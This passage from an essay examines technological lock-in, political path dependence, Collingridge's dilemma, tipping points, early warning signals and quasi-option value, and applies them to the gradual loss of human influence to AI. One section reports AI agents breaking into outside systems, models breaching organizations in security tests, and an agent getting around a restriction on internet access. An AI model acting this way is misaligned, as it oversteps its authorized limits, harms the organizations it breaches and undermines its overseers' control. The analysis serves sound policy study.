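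Preventing this at the start would have been cheap. Someone who wanted people to use B would have to pay the first adopter a little over 6 to make up the difference. The second would need 5.7, because B has improved slightly, and after 20 people B would no longer need a subsidy, for a total of about 63. If 60 people have already chosen A, however, the payments have to start at 12 and continue for 40 people, for a total of about 246.

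The switch may also stop being worthwhile. If only 40 more people will ever need the technology, they would get a total of 718 from A but only 394 from B. B would have been the better choice for all 100, but A is now better for the remaining 40.

Increasing returns have several sources. One is learning, since people improve a technology by using it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once engineers had experience of them in flight. Networks are another source, because a railway gains more from a track gauge that its neighbors also use.

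Sunk costs, meaning money that nobody can get back, also favor the existing choice. A factory will keep a machine that costs $8 an item to run if a new one would cost $10 an item including its purchase price, even if the old machine was the worse buy.

Finally, people may choose an option because they expect others to choose it, and this happens inside organizations too. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares an organization's shared codes and information channels to long-lasting machinery, because its members can't work together without them and replacing them is expensive.

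### QWERTY and the case against it

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how the Milwaukee printer Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to keep the metal bars carrying the letters from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and brought the layout close to its final form. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had only about 5,000 of these machines, and rival designs without the jamming problem were appearing. The main row of one rival keyboard held ten letters that could spell more than 70 percent of English words.

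Then people learned to type by touch, using a method designed for Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Firms bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists couldn't easily retrain, so by about 1905 the main makers of rival machines offered QWERTY too.

David thought the industry had settled on the wrong system. He cited 1940s US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on the rival Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of returning to full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who had patented the keyboard, supervised the study, and that it was rigged in the keyboard's favor. Other studies found that the Dvorak keyboard had little or no advantage.

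They also argue that Arthur's example leaves out much of what people do to avoid such traps. If a company owned technology B, it could pay early adopters to choose it and earn the money back from later ones. Buyers who expected a hundred others to follow could choose B from the start. Arthur's 1983 model rules out both responses by assuming that nobody owns the technologies and that people's payoffs don't depend on later choices.

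Real markets have sometimes abandoned a product that had an early lead. Sony's Betamax video recorder had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years, but VHS outsold it within months because the larger VHS cassette could record for longer, as Liebowitz and Margolis report in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. In 2009 the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether people in laboratory markets would stay with an inferior product and found no case in which they did, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021).

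QWERTY is weak evidence that markets get stuck with bad products when a better one is known and worth the cost of switching. But Liebowitz and Margolis don't count a choice as inefficient if nobody could have known at the time that it was worse, even if people later regret it and would find it costly to change. They accept that such choices are common. A gradual loss of human influence could easily come about through them. Each delegation might look sensible when a manager approves it, and by the time its effects are known, reversing it might cost more than any one organization would gain.

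### Why politics may be harder to reverse

Liebowitz and Margolis concede that bad outcomes may last much longer outside markets. Nobody can get rich by selling a better government the way an inventor can by selling a better product. People who would gain from removing a dictator can't sign a contract to buy him out, because no court would make him keep his side.

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, gives four reasons to expect strong increasing returns in politics:

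- Political action is mostly collective. A customer can change banks alone, but a voter can't change the tax system unless millions of others agree.
- Formal institutions resist change. A constitution may require a two-thirds majority for an amendment, and its rules bind people who never accepted them.
- People who hold authority can use it to gain more, as Fidesz did when it rewrote Hungary's electoral rules.
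- Political results are hard to interpret. Anyone can tell whether a kettle boils water, but economists may argue for years about whether a job-training program worked.

Early events have more effect than later ones in self-reinforcing processes. Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color. If the first ball is red, the chance that the next one is red rises from a half to two-thirds. After a thousand draws, one more red ball barely changes that chance. A rule on how courts may use AI could similarly have more effect if it is adopted before courts buy their systems and train their staff.

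This argument gives reasons to expect lock-in but doesn't measure how common it is, and some evidence points the other way. Liebowitz and Margolis cite research finding that when US states began passing laws on limited liability companies, they tended to adopt similar rules, but not necessarily those the first states had chosen. Fidesz also eventually lost power, although it had protected itself in the ways Pierson's argument would predict.

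### Collingridge's dilemma, and a further difficulty

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. Early on, a government can easily change the technology's course, but it doesn't yet know what harm to prevent. By the time the harm is clear, people and firms have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Better forecasting can help only a little, so Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct.

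The dilemma assumes that the government stays as capable as it was at the start. If the technology also weakens the government, control becomes harder for a second reason. In Arthur's example, a government with 250 to spend on subsidies could barely afford to switch people to B after 60 adoptions. But if the spread of A reduced its usable tax revenue, so that it had only 150 by then, it would have had to act by about the thirtieth adoption, when the switch cost around 140. Someone who tracked only the rising cost of the switch would think the government had twice as long.

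To replace a technology, a government needs both money and people who understand the technology well enough to do it. The people who once did may have lost the skill or gone to work for the supplier.

### Public bodies that depend on a supplier

A hypothetical city pays caseworkers $5 million a year to decide on housing benefits. It replaces most of them with an AI system that costs $2 million a year. Ten years later, the supplier raises the price to $6 million. The caseworkers would now be cheaper, but the city would have to spend another $6 million to recruit and train them. Going back would save $1 million a year, so the city would need six years to recover that expense. A mayor who faces an election in three years will probably keep paying the supplier.

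All the sources of increasing returns apply here. The supplier's system has learned from the city's cases, other departments have connected their records to it, the city has spent money on training, and young people don't study for a job they expect to disappear.

Britain's Post Office shows how long a public body can depend on a supplier's system after it is found to be faulty. In about 2000 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. More than 900 people who ran local branches were convicted of crimes such as theft and false accounting, in many cases because Horizon showed money as missing. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in the system could have caused such shortfalls. The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2025 because it had no replacement ready. The difficulty would be similar with an AI system, since a court can establish that a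 system is faulty much faster than an organization can replace it.

A manual alternative makes such dependence less dangerous. In May 2021, Ireland's public health service shut down its computers after criminals broke into them. Hospitals canceled many appointments, but staff went back to pen and paper to keep treating patients during the months it took to restore the systems. They could do this because doctors and nurses still made the decisions and the computers mostly held the records. If an AI system had been making the decisions, paper forms would have been much less useful.

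AI may make it easier to change suppliers. A city that gives its AI system instructions in ordinary English can give them to a competitor's system too, and AI can help programmers move old records and software. This would protect the city from a sudden price increase, but it wouldn't help the city return decisions to people, because every competing supplier would be selling a replacement for those people. A market in AI systems can therefore be highly competitive while the choice to use AI at all becomes harder to reverse.

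### Pledges and pauses at AI companies

Competition can also make it hard for a company to stop on its own. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that stops alone loses customers and investors while its rivals continue, so the pledge would have been hardest to keep when the race was closest.

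Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work that summer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organizations during security tests, said on August 31 that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

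These pauses count against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. Anthropic paused some work even though it had given up its broader pledge. But both companies were responding to break-ins they could see and that threatened their reputations. A slow transfer of decisions from people to AI might never give them a similar reason to pause.

The first pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. On September 20, another of its agents got around a restriction on internet access, and OpenAI then announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its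 authorized limits in internal tests. On September 29, both companies and four others signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, so the companies can still decide when to pause and when to resume.

Employees of AI companies have some influence over their employers' decisions. The open letter that some of them signed in 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, can't bind an employer, but a company that needs its researchers has reason to listen to them. If AI systems take over more of the research, the company will need its researchers less, and a similar letter a few years later might have less effect. Collingridge's dilemma doesn't account for this loss of influence.

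Pausing is also much easier than reversing. A company that stops training a model keeps its staff, computers and earlier models, so it can start again within days. Its customers can usually keep using the models it has released. To reverse course, banks, courts and benefit offices would have to take decisions back from AI, rehire and train people, and rebuild abandoned procedures. The 2026 pauses didn't test whether anyone could do that. In Arthur's example, a pause after 60 adoptions leaves all 60 people using A, and when it ends, the next person still gets 16 from A and only 4 from B.

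## Points of no return and whether they can be seen in advance

The hypothetical city that replaced its caseworkers with an AI system could pass a point of no return in three ways. It could lose everyone experienced enough to train new caseworkers. It could keep some trainers but start hiring too late for the new caseworkers to be ready when the supplier's contract ends. Or it could have the trainers, the money and the time, but be run by people who no longer want caseworkers.

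### Three meanings of "point of no return"

A recovery threshold is a state from which a system can no longer recover without outside help. At that point, the city might still recover by borrowing trainers from a neighbor that never bought the AI system. If every city bought the system in the same few years, no neighbor would have trainers to lend.

A deadline is the latest date on which a given remedy still works, so it depends on the remedy. A city that can hire trained caseworkers from elsewhere within six months has a later deadline than one that needs three years to train its own.

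There may also be a point after which those in power could still act but would no longer choose to. This could happen in the states that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, which no longer depend on their citizens' taxes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that putting people back in charge of benefit decisions would cost a government $1 billion a year. If it refuses, unhappy citizens work less and evade more tax, which costs it 4 percent of its revenue from wage taxes. When that revenue is $50 billion, refusing costs $2 billion, so the government makes the change. Once the revenue falls below $25 billion, refusing costs less than the change would, and the government does nothing, even if taxes on AI companies have made it richer than ever. Real governments also act out of conviction or fear of losing elections, so tax figures alone aren't enough to predict when this point will come.

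Confusing these meanings can lead people to give up too early or relax too soon. A city that has missed the deadline for one remedy may still have time for another, and proof that a country could still rebuild its courts is not evidence that its rulers intend to.

### Why restoring the old conditions may not be enough

Hysteresis means that restoring the old conditions doesn't restore the old state. It kept the parties apart in Macy and colleagues' simulated legislature. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, explains that hysteresis occurs when a system has two stable states under the same conditions.

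Scheffer and colleagues use a simple model of social attitudes that shows how this works:

$$A_t = \tanh(P + c\,A_{t-1} + \text{random shock})$$

*A* is a society's average attitude, from −1 if everyone is content to 1 if everyone wants change. *P* is how serious people think their problems are (at 0, they have no reason to lean either way), and *c* is the pressure to agree with their peers. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1.

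If *c* is 2 and there are no shocks, a contented society stays fairly contented as its problems grow. When *P* reaches 0.5, the average attitude is still about −0.80, but when *P* rises just above 0.53, the average jumps to about 0.99. If the leaders then reduce the problems until *P* is back at 0.5, almost everyone still wants change, because almost everyone else does. Even when *P* is 0, the average attitude is 0.96, and *P* has to fall below −0.53 before people become content again. If *c* is 0.5, the average attitude changes gradually, and returning *P* to an earlier value also returns the average attitude to its earlier value.

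Something similar could happen in the benefits office. Caseworkers stay in practice by deciding cases, and they teach newcomers as they work. Suppose people must decide at least 300 of the office's cases a year for anyone to stay good enough to teach. If the number falls to 250, the last teachers eventually leave. Sending people 300 cases again, or even 1,000, won't bring the teachers back, and the city would need a training school it never needed before.

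Thresholds of this kind may be less common than the models suggest. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that most studies of ecological tipping points rely on models rather than data, and cites a large review of field data that could rarely detect abrupt responses to small changes. Ecosystems vary and adapt, so they may change gradually. People adapt too, and a society's capacity to respond might decline steadily without ever crossing a threshold.

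### Working out a deadline

A steady decline still creates deadlines. Suppose a society's response capacity starts at 1 and falls by 8 percent a year, while the capacity it needs starts at 0.4 and rises by 5 percent a year because the problem is growing. These numbers are invented too:

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Capacity needed | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

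The two lines cross when

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.4}{\ln (0.92/1.05)} \approx 6.9 \text{ years}$$

If a remedy takes three years to work, people must start it by about year 4. At that point the society still has 47 percent more capacity than it needs to handle the problem, so most people would see no reason to hurry. The same would be true in the model in which a problem shrank for six years before growing out of control.

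Small errors in estimating the rates change the deadline for starting the remedy. If capacity falls by 10 percent a year instead of 8, the remedy has to start by about year 3. If it falls by 6 percent, the remedy can start as late as a little after year 5. Few institutions could measure their own decline that precisely.

The calculation also assumes that the remedy takes three years no matter when it starts. Declining capacity may slow the remedy, because fewer people are left to plan it, teach and check the results. If its duration rises in inverse proportion to capacity, so that a remedy taking three years at full capacity takes four at three-quarters, the latest start moves from about year 4 to about year 3.

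### Deadlines in climate research

Climate researchers have used real data to calculate deadlines for cutting emissions. *On determining the point of no return in climate change* (van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues, 2017) estimates the latest year in which the world could start cutting emissions by about 4 percent a year and still have a 90 percent chance of keeping warming in 2100 below 2°C. That year falls between 2022 and 2029, depending on how emissions develop before the cuts.

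The deadline was about 30 years later under the assumption that people could set the amount of carbon dioxide in the air directly. People actually control only emissions, and because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long, its concentration keeps rising for a while after emissions begin to fall. Building skill involves a similar delay, because the trainees a ministry hires this year won't be experienced staff until years later.

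Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, considered those models too idealized, although three of the four researchers had worked on the earlier paper. They built a new one from a large set of climate simulations and varied both the remedy and the acceptable risk:

| Remedy | Required chance of staying below 2°C | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable share rises 2 points a year | 95% | 2022 |
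| Renewable share rises 2 points a year | 67% | 2035 |
| The same, plus removing carbon dioxide from the air late in the century | 67% | 2042 |
| Renewable share rises 5 points a year | 67% | 2045 |

The target is the same in every row, but the deadlines differ by up to 23 years. Anyone who gives a single point of no return has therefore chosen a remedy and an acceptable level of risk, whether or not they say so.

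If the slower remedy starts in 2040 instead of 2035, the chance of staying below 2°C falls from 67 to 47 percent. That is a serious loss, but nothing dramatic happens in 2035 itself, and acting in 2040 would still be far better than not acting.

Van Zalinge and colleagues also compared two versions of a very simple climate model, one with a tipping point and one without. In a scenario with moderate emissions, where temperatures could stay above the safe limit for up to 20 years, the deadline was 2088 with the tipping point and 2095 without it. A society can therefore run out of time even if its decline has no tipping point. The deadline also depended on how long temperatures could stay above the limit. In the version with the tipping point, it was 2071 if no such years were allowed and 2116 if 50 were.

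Van Zalinge and colleagues warn against putting much weight on their exact years, even though they could express their target in degrees and estimate the remedy's effect. There is no agreed scale for a society's response capacity, and nobody knows how much of it a given problem requires, so a date for the loss of human influence would be a guess. A single office could make a better estimate for itself, because it can count its trained staff and knows how long training takes.

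### Slower recovery as a warning

Another approach is to look for signs that a threshold is near without calculating where it is. Some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a threshold, which is called critical slowing down. A ball in a steep bowl rolls back quickly after a push. If the bowl becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to return and a smaller push can knock it out.

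A court's backlog can illustrate the statistics. Each month, part of any unusual backlog carries over to the next month, and a new random shock, such as a judge's illness, adds to it or reduces it:

$$x_{t+1} = \rho\,x_t + \text{shock}$$

Here *x* is the number of waiting cases above or below normal, and ρ is the share of that difference that carries over from one month to the next. If a strike leaves 100 extra cases and ρ is 0.5, the excess falls to 50 after a month and 25 after two. If ρ is 0.9, the excess falls to 90 and then 81, and takes almost seven months to halve.

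Someone who had only the monthly figures could still detect the change. When more carries over, each month looks more like the one before, so autocorrelation, the correlation between one month's figure and the next, rises. Shocks also pile up before the earlier ones have faded, which increases the variance, a measure of how widely the figures spread:

$$\text{variance of } x = \frac{\text{variance of the shocks}}{1-\rho^2}$$

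The variance of the backlog is 1.33 times that of the shocks when the carry-over is 0.5, and 5.3 times when it is 0.9, even though the shocks are no larger.

Scheffer and colleagues used this pattern as evidence that Pueblo societies lost resilience before four of five transformations. They used wood from archaeological sites to count the trees felled for building each year, reasoning that unrest and doubts about the future would disrupt ordinary construction. They removed the slow trends and measured autocorrelation within a moving window, usually 60 years long. Across all five transformations, they estimated a probability of 0.0038 that the rises in autocorrelation would occur by chance. Variance usually rose as well.

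The slowing appeared while these societies seemed to be thriving. Bad harvests don't explain it well, since serious dips in maize growing conditions occurred throughout each period without ending it. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that villages became more fragile as they grew, perhaps because fields were farther away and wealth was less equal.

The exception, and the most important case, came in the late 1200s, when the entire remaining farming population left the northern part of the region with no clear signal in the decades before. The record for that period was short, so the researchers had to use a 20-year window, and a signal may have been lost in the noise. They think it more likely that a severe change in climate and pressure from outside drove people away. A society watching for critical slowing down might therefore have had warning of the other changes, which it survived, but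 not of this departure.

### Why such warnings can mislead

Researchers usually test warning signals on systems they already know collapsed, which can make the signals look better than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) demonstrated this with simulated animal populations. Conditions in the simulation never changed, so no population was being pushed toward a threshold, but some died out by chance. They selected 266 of these and examined the period just before each collapse. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more than in runs that weren't selected for collapse.

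A population usually bounces back after a bad year, so one that collapses by chance has typically had several bad years in quick succession. Its last few counts therefore resemble each other and lie far from the average. These patterns produce both warning signals, even though the population's resilience has not changed.

The Pueblo study may have this problem. Scheffer and colleagues studied periods that had ended in a collapse of construction and identified the start of each collapse by eye. They left out the collapses themselves, and a short run of bad luck affects a 60-year window less than a shorter one. But they estimated the role of chance by scrambling data from the same periods, which doesn't correct for how they chose those periods. A stronger test would also include long periods that didn't end in a transformation.

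The fallacy also matters to anyone using a signal to predict the future. Suppose 5 of a country's 100 benefits offices are close to losing the ability to work without AI. A warning signal catches 80 percent of these offices but also goes off in 10 percent of the other 95. It will flag four offices that are close to losing the ability and nine or ten that are not, so about 70 percent of its alarms will be false. After a few false alarms, officials may well stop responding.

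*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) points out that variance may rise when no transition is coming, or fail to rise before one, and that some sudden transitions may give no warning. Falling survey response rates could also mislead, because fewer answers make the figures noisier even if the society hasn't changed.

Lohmann adds that critical slowing down is a sign of one kind of tipping, in which conditions change slowly and the system keeps up until its old state becomes unstable. A large shock can also push a system out of a state that is still stable. A system may also tip because conditions change too fast, even though it could have tolerated the same change at a slower pace. For example, courts might train enough judges to check an AI system's work if they adopt it over 20 years, but not if they adopt it in three. Since AI is changing quickly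 compared with most institutions, tipping caused by fast change may be the more relevant danger, and critical slowing down doesn't reliably reveal it.

Even a correct warning doesn't show how much of a system will collapse. In simulations, the Greenland ice sheet has several stable states, including some in which only the north or only the south has collapsed. Similarly, a court system that was recovering more slowly from disruptions could be about to stop working, or to lose only its ability to handle complicated cases.

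Finally, Lohmann argues that predictions of human-caused climate tipping points need an especially strong theory, because there are no earlier cases to check the methods against. Predictions about losing influence to AI also have no earlier cases to check against, and the theory behind them is much weaker than in climate science.

### Testing institutions directly

The most direct way to find out whether an office can still work without AI is to turn the AI off and see whether the staff can do the job. This test, which has no equivalent for an ice sheet, doesn't require 60 years of data or guesses about capacity based on fluctuations in other figures.

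A benefits office could test its caseworkers on past applications with known correct answers and record how many they get right and how long they take. The test should use ordinary staff on an ordinary day, since a manager who knows the date can bring in the few people who still remember the rules. It also needs enough cases. A fall in accuracy from 90 percent on one test to 85 percent on the next could easily be due to chance if each test has 200 cases, but probably not if each has 1,000.

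The office can use ordinary breakdowns of the AI system to test how well it recovers, by recording how many days it takes to clear each resulting backlog. If the backlog from similar failures took three days to clear in one year and nine days four years later, the office has directly measured its slower recovery. It must also record who did the work, because a fast recovery isn't evidence of the caseworkers' ability if the AI cleared the backlog when it came back on.

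A measurement is useful only if someone acts on it, so an office could agree in advance on a result that would oblige it to respond. Officials can set this trigger while they still want to keep the capacity being measured, so that the decision doesn't depend on their willingness later. The trigger also prevents them from explaining away each small decline.

The deadline example shows where to set a trigger. Waiting until capacity falls to the level needed would leave no time for a remedy that takes three years. With yearly tests, a trigger at 1.5 times that level would also be slightly too late. Capacity is 1.68 times the level needed at the year 3 test and 1.47 times at the year 4 test, so the remedy would start in year 4 and finish just after the lines cross. A trigger at 1.7 would go off in year 3. An office that tests itself less often needs an earlier trigger.

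But an office that sets its own trigger could abandon it, just as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when it rewrote its own safety policy. A trigger that a court or auditor can enforce is harder to abandon, provided that the court or auditor can still judge the results.

### When a test comes too late

The best objection to these tests is that an organization may discover it has lost an ability only when it tries to use it. If the first serious exercise takes place ten years after the organization adopted the AI system, and nobody can decide a case correctly, the test has confirmed the loss too late to prevent it.

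Exercises are less likely to miss a gradual decline if they start before the handover and record degrees of success. A yearly pass-or-fail exercise can produce eight passes and then a failure, while a record of speed and accuracy might have shown the decline from the third year. Testing one office at a time also helps, because a failure in one city can warn others that adopted the system a few years later. It helps much less if they all bought the same system at the same time.

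Offices should also test whether they can rebuild a skill, since they may lose that ability before they lose the skill itself. Ten caseworkers in their sixties might pass every exercise until they retire, even though the office hasn't successfully trained anyone for years. A city that tested only its current staff could cross its recovery threshold while their scores were still perfect. To detect the loss, the office would have to take on a few beginners and see whether they become competent.

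Some powers are hard to test on a small scale. Nobody could be sure that Hungarian voters could still remove Orbán until they did, and if the rules had kept him in office despite a clear majority against him, they would have found out on election night. A parliament also has to give the order to find out whether it can make a ministry stop using an AI system, but it could start with a minor system. If it repeated the test every year, it could discover that a ministry would not or could not comply while the consequences were still small.

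## Acting before the capacity to act declines

A benefits office that keeps a few caseworkers' skills current pays for them every year and may never need them. Whether the money is well spent depends on what the office might learn in the meantime and whether it could still act on it. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly in relation to forests and polluted lakes.

### The value of not committing yet

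Suppose a landowner can clear an old forest for farming now or decide next year. She can't get the forest back once she clears it, but if she waits, she may learn that one of its plants is valuable, and she can still clear the land if she finds no such plant. Quasi-option value is the extra value of avoiding an irreversible choice when more information is on the way. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in a separate paper that year, showed that people who ignore the chance to learn will be too ready to clear the land.

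Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, calculate the value of waiting in a partly hypothetical case. A wild relative of corn grows in the mountains of Mexico. Unlike ordinary corn, it is perennial, so breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow. Fisher and Hanemann assume that developing the land would bring average future benefits of $3.1 billion, while preserving it would bring less than $0.8 billion. Waiting is still worth $328 million, because the plant might turn out to be more valuable than the development. The owner should develop the land now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million.

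Quasi-option value doesn't depend on risk aversion. Even someone who cares only about the average result should value the chance to learn before making an irreversible choice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that environmental economists also use the term "option value" for a concept that does depend on risk aversion. For example, a cautious person may pay extra to be sure that a park stays open in case she wants to visit.

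Quasi-option value is also narrower than the general value of flexibility. Keeping a choice open has no quasi-option value if no new information will arrive, or if the information couldn't change the decision. Michael Hanemann, in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), distinguishes it from the overall value of information as well. If clearing the forest pays so well that the owner will do it this year regardless, next year's plant survey is worth nothing to her. The quasi-option value of keeping the forest is what the survey would be worth if the forest were still standing. Some of Hanemann's conclusions change when the owner can choose to clear part of the land, so applying them to institutions that hand over a few decisions at a time requires care.

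### When waiting costs more than acting

Doing nothing can also be irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe lakes where pollution reduces the trout and another species takes their place. Cleaning the water later may not bring the trout back. They call a period critical if people who fail to control pollution during it can expect that controlling it later will never be worthwhile, whatever they learn afterward.

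The value of waiting depends on still being able to respond later, as an example with invented numbers shows. A society faces a 50 percent chance of a harm that would cost it 100. Prevention costs 30 and is certain to work if the society acts now. If later action is also certain to work, the society can wait to find out whether the harm is coming and pay 30 only if it is, which averages 15. Waiting therefore saves 15 on average, and this saving is its quasi-option value.

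Now suppose that later action works only 40 percent of the time. If the harm is coming, the society pays 30 and still has a 60 percent chance of losing 100, for an average total of 90. The harm is coming half the time, so waiting costs 45 on average. Waiting costs the same as acting now when later action works 70 percent of the time.

The warning can also fail to arrive. If later action is certain to work but the warning comes only half the time, a society facing the harm loses 30 with a warning and 100 without one, an average of 65. The expected loss from waiting is then 32.5.

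| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Wait, with a certain warning and certain later action | 15 |
| Spend 5 to keep both reliable, then wait | 20 |
| Act now | 30 |
| Wait, with a warning half the time | 32.5 |
| Wait, with later action that works 40 percent of the time | 45 |

Spending 5 to keep both the warning and the response reliable is the cheapest choice, unless they would have stayed reliable without it. Acting now becomes cheaper only if this spending exceeds 15.

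If *w* is the chance that the warning arrives and *s* is the chance that later action works, then

$$\text{average cost of waiting} = 50 - w\,(50s - 15)$$

as long as *s* is at least 0.3. Below that, paying 30 would prevent less than 30 of harm on average, so even a perfect warning would be useless and the society would have missed its critical period. Small losses also add up. When the warning and the response are each 80 percent reliable, waiting costs exactly 30, so it no longer saves anything.

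The usual argument for waiting therefore assumes that people will still be able to learn and act later. This is reasonable for the landowner, who can cut down the trees just as easily next year, but much less so if the problem itself may close newspapers, weaken unions or leave nobody who can do the work without AI.

Not every decline is a reason to act at once. Fisher and Hanemann also consider pollution whose damage becomes irreversible only after a delay, so people get another chance to control it. The prospect of learning more can then strengthen or weaken the case for acting now. Even a rough estimate of its deadline gives a society a better idea of whether it will get that second chance.

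### Policies can be irreversible too

Restrictions have costs that nobody can recover. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studies two conflicting reasons for caution about pollution. People may want to pollute less now in case the damage is permanent, but also to spend less on pollution controls in case the equipment turns out to be a waste. For example, a power company that installs scrubbers to clean its smoke can't get its money back if scientists later find that the smoke did little harm.

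*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) finds that greater uncertainty always favors more delay in its models. In one example, a pollutant never breaks down and its total amount changes randomly. If those changes are modest, society should act when the total reaches 6.7 million tons. If they are four times as large, it should wait until the total reaches 16.2 million tons. Waiting another month adds only that month's pollution, while adopting the policy commits society to its entire future cost.

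Pindyck acknowledges that assuming none of this cost is recoverable may be extreme. In contrast to his results, Saphores and Carr find that society should cut emissions immediately when uncertainty about the environment is large enough. Pindyck also assumes that society can adopt the policy at any later date, at the same cost and with the same effect. If the capacity to respond is declining, delay has a disadvantage that his models leave out.

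Politics can make a policy hard to reverse even if it required little investment. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims groups political inflexibility with sunk costs and reports that together they often affect the best policy more than irreversible environmental damage does. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, for example, outlasted the technology it was meant for. Parliament wrote it for heavy steam engines, limiting them to four miles an hour on country roads and requiring someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878, but the speed limit lasted until 1896 and also applied to the first light motor cars.

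### The case against restricting AI early

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies unless those who want to restrict one first make a convincing case that it would do serious harm. For AI, this argument relies partly on the benefits people would lose under restrictions. In the randomized trial of colonoscopy that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth by 14.4 percentage points. If a hospital that examines 5,000 patients a year could expect the same gain, delaying AI by two years would mean missing growths in about 1,440 patients. Doctors might find many of them later, but finding a growth after it became cancer would be too late to prevent the disease.

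Early rules may also target the wrong problem, which is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. A legislature worried about lost jobs might limit how many workers a bank can replace with AI, then find that the greater loss of influence was among loan officers who kept their jobs but stopped making decisions. The limit would have cost the bank money without giving those loan officers any more influence.

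Finally, people learn about some technologies only by using them. Arrow and Fisher's argument works best when information arrives whatever the landowner does. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that if only an irreversible commitment produces new information, the case for holding back can disappear. He illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms. Similarly, researchers could test whether AI weakens doctors' skills only because hospitals had started using it. But the hospitals could turn the system off, so their commitment was reversible. Trials like this let people learn about AI while they can still change course, but such trials can't reveal effects that appear only when a whole country has adopted it.

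### Preserving capacity without banning AI

People who worry about losing influence to AI can argue that society can preserve its capacity to respond without restricting the use of AI. A city can let an AI system decide most benefit claims while keeping enough caseworkers to take over. A government can pay for a better labor force survey, publish court records or require banks to report how many loan decisions their AI systems make.

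This avoids many of the objections to early restriction. Patients still get the benefits, and researchers can learn from real use. Officials also don't need to predict which harm will occur, because the same survey or court can help with many problems.

Giving up a capacity is usually easier than rebuilding it. A city can move its spare caseworkers to other jobs within months, but training new ones may take years. Keeping them therefore has a quasi-option value, as long as the city might later learn of a reason to use them.

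But preserving capacity can itself require restricting AI. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, making people do a fifth of their tasks without AI preserved some of their skill. If the hospital with 5,000 patients did the same, and AI brought the same benefit as before, then in about 144 patients a year doctors would miss growths that they would have found with AI. That is a fifth as many patients as under a complete ban, but these patients might still have preferred that their doctors use AI. Where the skill matters less or fades slowly, the hospital could use simulators or fewer sessions without AI.

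Preserving the capacity to act may also cost more than the danger justifies. In the worked example, if the harm had a 5 percent chance instead of 50, ignoring it would cost 5 on average. Spending 5 on capacity and then waiting would cost 6.5, so the society should do nothing. But if the same capacity protected against ten separate harms, each with a 5 percent chance, ignoring them all would cost 50 on average, while preserving the capacity and responding when needed would cost 20. General capacities such as good statistics and independent courts are therefore easier to justify than a separate backup for every AI system. These general capacities still need funding every year, and the voters in Healy and Malhotra's study didn't reward presidents for spending on preparedness.

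A society can also preserve the wrong capacity. Bollyky and colleagues found that countries that scored well on pandemic preparedness indexes didn't have fewer COVID-19 infections. A benefits office could likewise train its caseworkers for a computer failure and then face an AI system that keeps working but treats some applicants unfairly. Even partly preserving the right capacity may not make waiting better than acting now. If spending 5 makes the warning certain but later action only 80 percent reliable, the total cost of waiting is 30, the same as acting now.

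The most serious danger is abuse. A government that can shut down any AI system in an emergency could shut down the one that an opposition newspaper uses to search leaked documents. Detailed records of who uses AI, and for what, could help researchers measure lost influence but could help the police find a government's critics. Orbán's long use of emergency decrees shows that temporary powers can become an ordinary way to govern. Such powers are also harder to end than a training program, because the people who hold them can use them to resist.

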